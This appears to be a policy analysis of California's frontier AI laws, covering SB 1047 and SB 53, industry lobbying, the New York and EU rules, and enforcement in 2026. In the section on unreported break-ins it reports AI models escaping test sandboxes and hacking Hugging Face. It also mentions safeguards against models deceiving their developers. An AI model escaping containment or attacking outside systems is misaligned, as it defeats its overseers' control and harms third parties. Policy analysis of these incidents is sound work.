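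The first premise of the codification argument was that developers say they test their models for catastrophic risk and limit that risk. The claim about testing has held up well for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and less well for companies that were slow to publish a framework or never did. Because the companies now promise less, the claim about limiting risk is weaker than it was. In 2024 Wiener could point to Anthropic's commitment to pause whether or not its rivals did, but writing Anthropic's February 2026 policy into law would create a much more conditional duty.

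The redundancy argument is weaker, since it depends on developers continuing their safety practices without a law. Some did, but the record from late 2025 onward is harder to interpret because some governments had begun to require safety frameworks. A company that kept publishing one may have been obeying the law rather than keeping its promise.

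## What happened when later laws made the practices compulsory

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage their risks and others check what they disclose. In July Wiener announced that he was expanding a pending bill, SB 53, to put this approach into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

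SB 53 and the laws that followed it are a partial test of the objections from 2024. If liability and vague standards were the real obstacles, opposition should have fallen once legislators removed them. The test is only partial because California removed much else at the same time.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", the companies that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

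A large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," the law's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law leaves the choice of approach to the developer. A company can change its framework whenever it likes but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

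When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

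Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under these rules, and only from large developers. The state could sue a developer that skipped a test its framework had promised, even if the model had hurt nobody. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. A developer that saved $25 million by cutting its tests short would still be better off financially after paying for several violations, unless bad publicity cost it the rest of the savings.

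The legislature made the codification argument in the law's findings. It acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but answered the redundancy argument by adding that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough.

### What California dropped

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. The table takes the ten duties from the earlier bill and shows what became of each.

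| Duty in SB 1047 | What SB 53 did with it |
|---|---|
| Test a model before releasing it | Left the tests to the developer's framework, but required a published summary |
| Put appropriate safeguards in place | Left them to the framework |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped it |
| Publish a safety and security protocol | Kept it, for large developers |
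| Secure the model against theft and misuse | Left the level of security to the framework |
| Be able to shut the model down promptly | Dropped it |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Dropped it |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Kept it, with 15 days to report and a narrower definition |
| Let employees take concerns to the authorities without retaliation | Kept it, mainly for employees who work on these risks |
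| Cloud providers must check certain customers | Dropped it |

California's SB 53 only partly codified what companies had promised. Every company that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to hold back a model whose risks it could not reduce enough, but SB 53 does not require this. It does require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, which companies had promised only in part or not at all. California mostly turned the promise to publish a plan into law and left the promises about safety to the companies' plans.

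SB 53 also defines disaster differently from SB 1047. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 1047's damage threshold was $500 million.

The whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified.

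SB 53 largely addressed the two main complaints of 2024. Wiener's office emphasized in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. It also has no general duty of reasonable care for a court to interpret, so a developer mainly has to do what it said in writing it would do.

### Who changed sides

Most of the big developers became less hostile:

| Organization | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
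|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position |
| Google | Opposed | No position of its own |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, while the legislature was still considering it. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Wiener had made this argument in 2024, and now a company the law would bind was making it too. Anthropic also argued that the law wasn't redundant, because without it developers might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to what it called the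 previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 53. Industry Insider called them among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents," and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, wrote that OpenAI had opposed it. But IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, citing Politico, found no public opposition from either company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded no public stance from them. The legislature's list of supporters and opponents, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), does not include OpenAI, Meta or Google. The better-supported account is that all three stayed officially neutral.

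Companies that stayed neutral on SB 53 may still have cared whether it passed. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom had asked California to accept compliance with other rules, without naming the bill. A company can also leave the objecting to an industry group it belongs to. TechNet represented Google, and Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* noted that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to two groups that opposed the bill, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress.

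The companies were friendlier after Newsom signed the bill. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, quoted a Meta spokesman who called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI's statement that it was "pleased" with the path to harmonization with federal rules. OpenAI had some reason to be pleased, because the law lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard for incident reports. But a company gives up nothing by praising a law that has already passed, so these statements are weaker evidence than Anthropic's endorsement.

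### Concessions in the last weeks

Wiener made substantial concessions in amendments dated 5 September. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
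- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- kept assessments of internal use out of public reports

The committee observed that dropping the audits went against the emphasis Newsom's own experts had placed on independent evaluation. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

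The concessions won over few of the registered opponents. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless amended. In September, it listed the same positions for all of them, but warned that some groups might not have had time to update theirs.

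The Chamber's coalition, which included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), thanked Wiener for the changes but still had objections. The first was that the law covered too few companies. The coalition argued that small developers could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar criticism of SB 1047. But DeepSeek's best-known models of the time used far less computing power than 10^26 operations, so the law would not have covered them whatever the company's revenue.

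The coalition also objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error." That amount is the maximum, and the law makes the penalty depend on how serious the violation is, so a court would be unlikely to impose it for a typing mistake. The coalition wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. This would be reasonable for a missing web page but much less so for a skipped safety test, because the public might have been using the model for weeks by the time the company ran the test.

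Its point about incident reports was better. A company may not understand what went wrong within 15 days. The law partly deals with this by requiring only a short, plain description at first and letting the company amend its report later.

The objection about vagueness had narrowed to what counts as a "specific and substantial danger" that an employee may report, and the objection about liability for other people's use of a model had narrowed to a request that the law exclude models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. The remaining objections were mostly about trade secrets, deadlines and fines.

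Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the approach as a whole. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told reporters after the signing that the law risked squeezing out startups and could lead to fifty different state regimes. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of one of the bill's sponsors, called the worries about startups "overblown," for much the same reason Wiener had given in 2024. The worry about other states was more reasonable, since New York was already considering its own law.

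### What the drop in opposition can show

Opposition fell roughly as expected if liability and vagueness were the real objections. The clearest example is Anthropic, which asked in July 2024 for a law that required a published plan and punished lies about it, and endorsed such a law a year later. Its earlier objections to SB 1047 therefore look sincere.

The evidence is harder to interpret for OpenAI, Google and Meta, because SB 53 also dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing dangerous models. A company that was sincerely worried about liability would have found the new bill easier to accept, but so would one that had never wanted anybody checking its work. A company's acceptance of SB 53 would therefore show that it could live with the new requirements, but not why it had objected to the earlier ones.

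A law with strict outside checks and no added liability would have made it easier to tell these explanations apart. California lawmakers proposed no such law in 2025, though SB 53 was somewhat closer to one before its September amendments.

The Chamber of Progress, which opposed both bills, called SB 53's rules "sweeping restrictions," although most large developers already published much of what the law required and the penalties were tiny compared with their revenue. It is hard to see what useful state law the group would have accepted if it found this one too sweeping. But the group had never promised to test a model, so its opposition is weak evidence about whether the companies that had made that promise were sincere.

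### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act was tougher than California's SB 53 when the New York legislature passed it in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta had opposed it through several affiliated groups, as had an industry group with ties to Google. Neither company took its own public position against SB 53, so a law's strength seems to have affected how hard their allies fought it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The changes kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

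Illinois followed in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) grouped the three states' laws together as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues credited SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws.

The European Union's AI Act already imposed binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, and its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, most frontier developers except Meta had signed the code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

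Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, though the European code was far more detailed. A company can reasonably object that one text specifies too little and another demands too much, but together the two complaints leave a fairly narrow range of rules that Meta would accept. After refusing to sign the code, Meta still had to comply with the Act by other means.

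The code also slightly weakens OpenAI's and Google's case against SB 1047. By signing it, both companies agreed to write safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, in many cases, let outsiders evaluate their models, so they evidently thought they could manage those duties. But the AI Act bound them whether or not they signed, so signing doesn't show that they wanted these duties or would have accepted them from California.

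Europe's rules are stricter but less public. A signer must give its safety framework to the European regulator but does not have to publish it in full, whereas a Californian framework can be vaguer but must appear on the company's website. Europe can also impose much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a large company. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but thought its penalties were relatively weak. He also wanted technically sound third-party evaluations.

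### The first year under the law

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the leading developers already had safety frameworks, so the law's first visible effect was on how they presented them. Anthropic, for example, had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy the law. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the legal requirements.

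This separation matters because two months later Anthropic dropped the promise to pause that was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in the legal document. But a company with two documents can choose which of its promises the state may enforce. The law still partly covers its voluntary promises, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything the company says about managing catastrophic risk.

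The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or working against the company, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that its framework was ambiguously worded and was meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods.

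Both sides were arguing about a sentence OpenAI had written. Before 2026, The Midas Project could have accused the company only of breaking a promise, perhaps in a complaint about deceptive advertising. Now violating the same sentence could lead to a penalty. But OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity in its own favor by rewriting the sentence for its next model. The Midas Project had no right to sue under SB 53, and the law does not require the Attorney General to respond to such complaints, so these allegations can remain unresolved.

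### Break-ins that nobody had to report

A more serious problem emerged in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident shows why:

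| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face hack compares |
|---|---|
| Theft of, access to or changes to a frontier model's weights that cause death or injury | No known deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known deaths or injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The closest match, but it requires both deception and evidence of greater catastrophic risk |

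Most of the definition applies only after somebody has been hurt. A fire code written this way would require a factory to report a fire that injured a worker, but not one that burned down the neighbor's empty warehouse. Reports of incidents that hurt nobody are often more useful, because they arrive while there is still time to prevent injuries.

Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. His claim is strongest on reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of the developer's controls, even if no one was injured. OpenAI would probably have had to tell the Attorney General about the hack within 72 hours, though it could have argued that breaking into one company did not demonstrate a greater risk of a $500 million attack. It is less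 clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack, because the models were still in testing and the bill's strictest rules applied when a developer was about to release one.

OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, which gives the redundancy argument some support. Three developers disclosed embarrassing failures that California did not require them to report. But Hugging Face could have made the hack public if OpenAI had not, and nobody outside the companies can know how many less visible incidents they did not disclose.

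On 21 August OpenAI asked California legislators to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including hacks that could expose another company's confidential information. The law already partly covered internal models through the framework and the confidential summaries, but it didn't require developers to report the kind of incident that had just happened.

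OpenAI's request was narrow and came after an embarrassing failure. It was still remarkable, because in 2024 the company had told California to leave frontier safety to the federal government, and now it was asking the state for more regulation. OpenAI was also rewriting its own safety rules because of the hack, so its practice and its view of the law changed at the same time.

### California moves back towards SB 1047

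Newsom changed course too, ordering state agencies on 18 September to develop new safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also told them to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law restores SB 1047's requirement that every frontier developer hire an auditor, but together they would provide qualified people to do the audits if such a requirement were adopted.

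The resulting proposals appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited flaws in outside systems. Under the recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and be able to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could limit how far companies use AI to design its successors.

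Several of these ideas come close to what Newsom rejected in 2024, and some go further. SB 1047 would have let developers write their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have needed a court order to shut a model down. The new standards would apply to all AI companies, which fits Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models.

They are still recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will have to decide whether to turn them into law.

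Outside assessments of SB 53 have been more favorable than this change of direction might suggest. AEI called compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues judged the law a "critical first step" but wanted California to get better information about serious incidents. Their judgment deserves some caution because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group whose approach the law adopted. He has since joined Anthropic, as the report discloses. But the July hack supports their criticism, and AEI's view is compatible with it, since a law can be the right starting point and still require too little.

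### Did the law change what companies promise?

SB 53 lets developers change their safety practices. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy several times in 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its rules after the hack. A developer now has to follow the current version of the framework SB 53 requires, but the next version doesn't have to be as strong.

SB 53 probably improved some practices. Developers must now cover internal use in their frameworks and send summaries of their assessments to the state, which no Seoul signer had clearly promised to do. The law probably did less to increase publication, because most leading developers had already published frameworks and the European code had already made many of them write one. It may not cover the companies that most needed a push, because a Seoul signer that never published a framework has no duty to do so under SB 53 unless it exceeds both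 the computing and revenue thresholds.

The hardest of these questions is whether the law led companies to promise less. They have an incentive to, since a developer can now pay a penalty for breaking a promise it did not have to make. Anthropic's decision to separate its legal framework from its voluntary policy is consistent with that incentive, but a careful company would also do this if it wanted to keep ambitious goals without having a court treat them as rules.

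The timing suggests that the law did not cause most of the weaker promises. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after the law took effect, but it blamed competition, which would have pushed developers the same way without the law. Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would reduce the pressure to cut back on safety. The law may have reduced the pressure to disclose less, but it did not assure developers that their rivals would also hold back a dangerous model.

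It is hard to measure the law's effect by comparing developers it covers with similar ones it doesn't. There are only a handful of frontier developers, most do business in both California and Europe, and the ones below the thresholds differ from the rest in size and resources. A before-and-after comparison is no easier, because the models, the competition and the European rules all changed in the same year.

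Some better evidence is due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on whistleblower reports. Both must combine and anonymize the information, so the public may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which developers had them.
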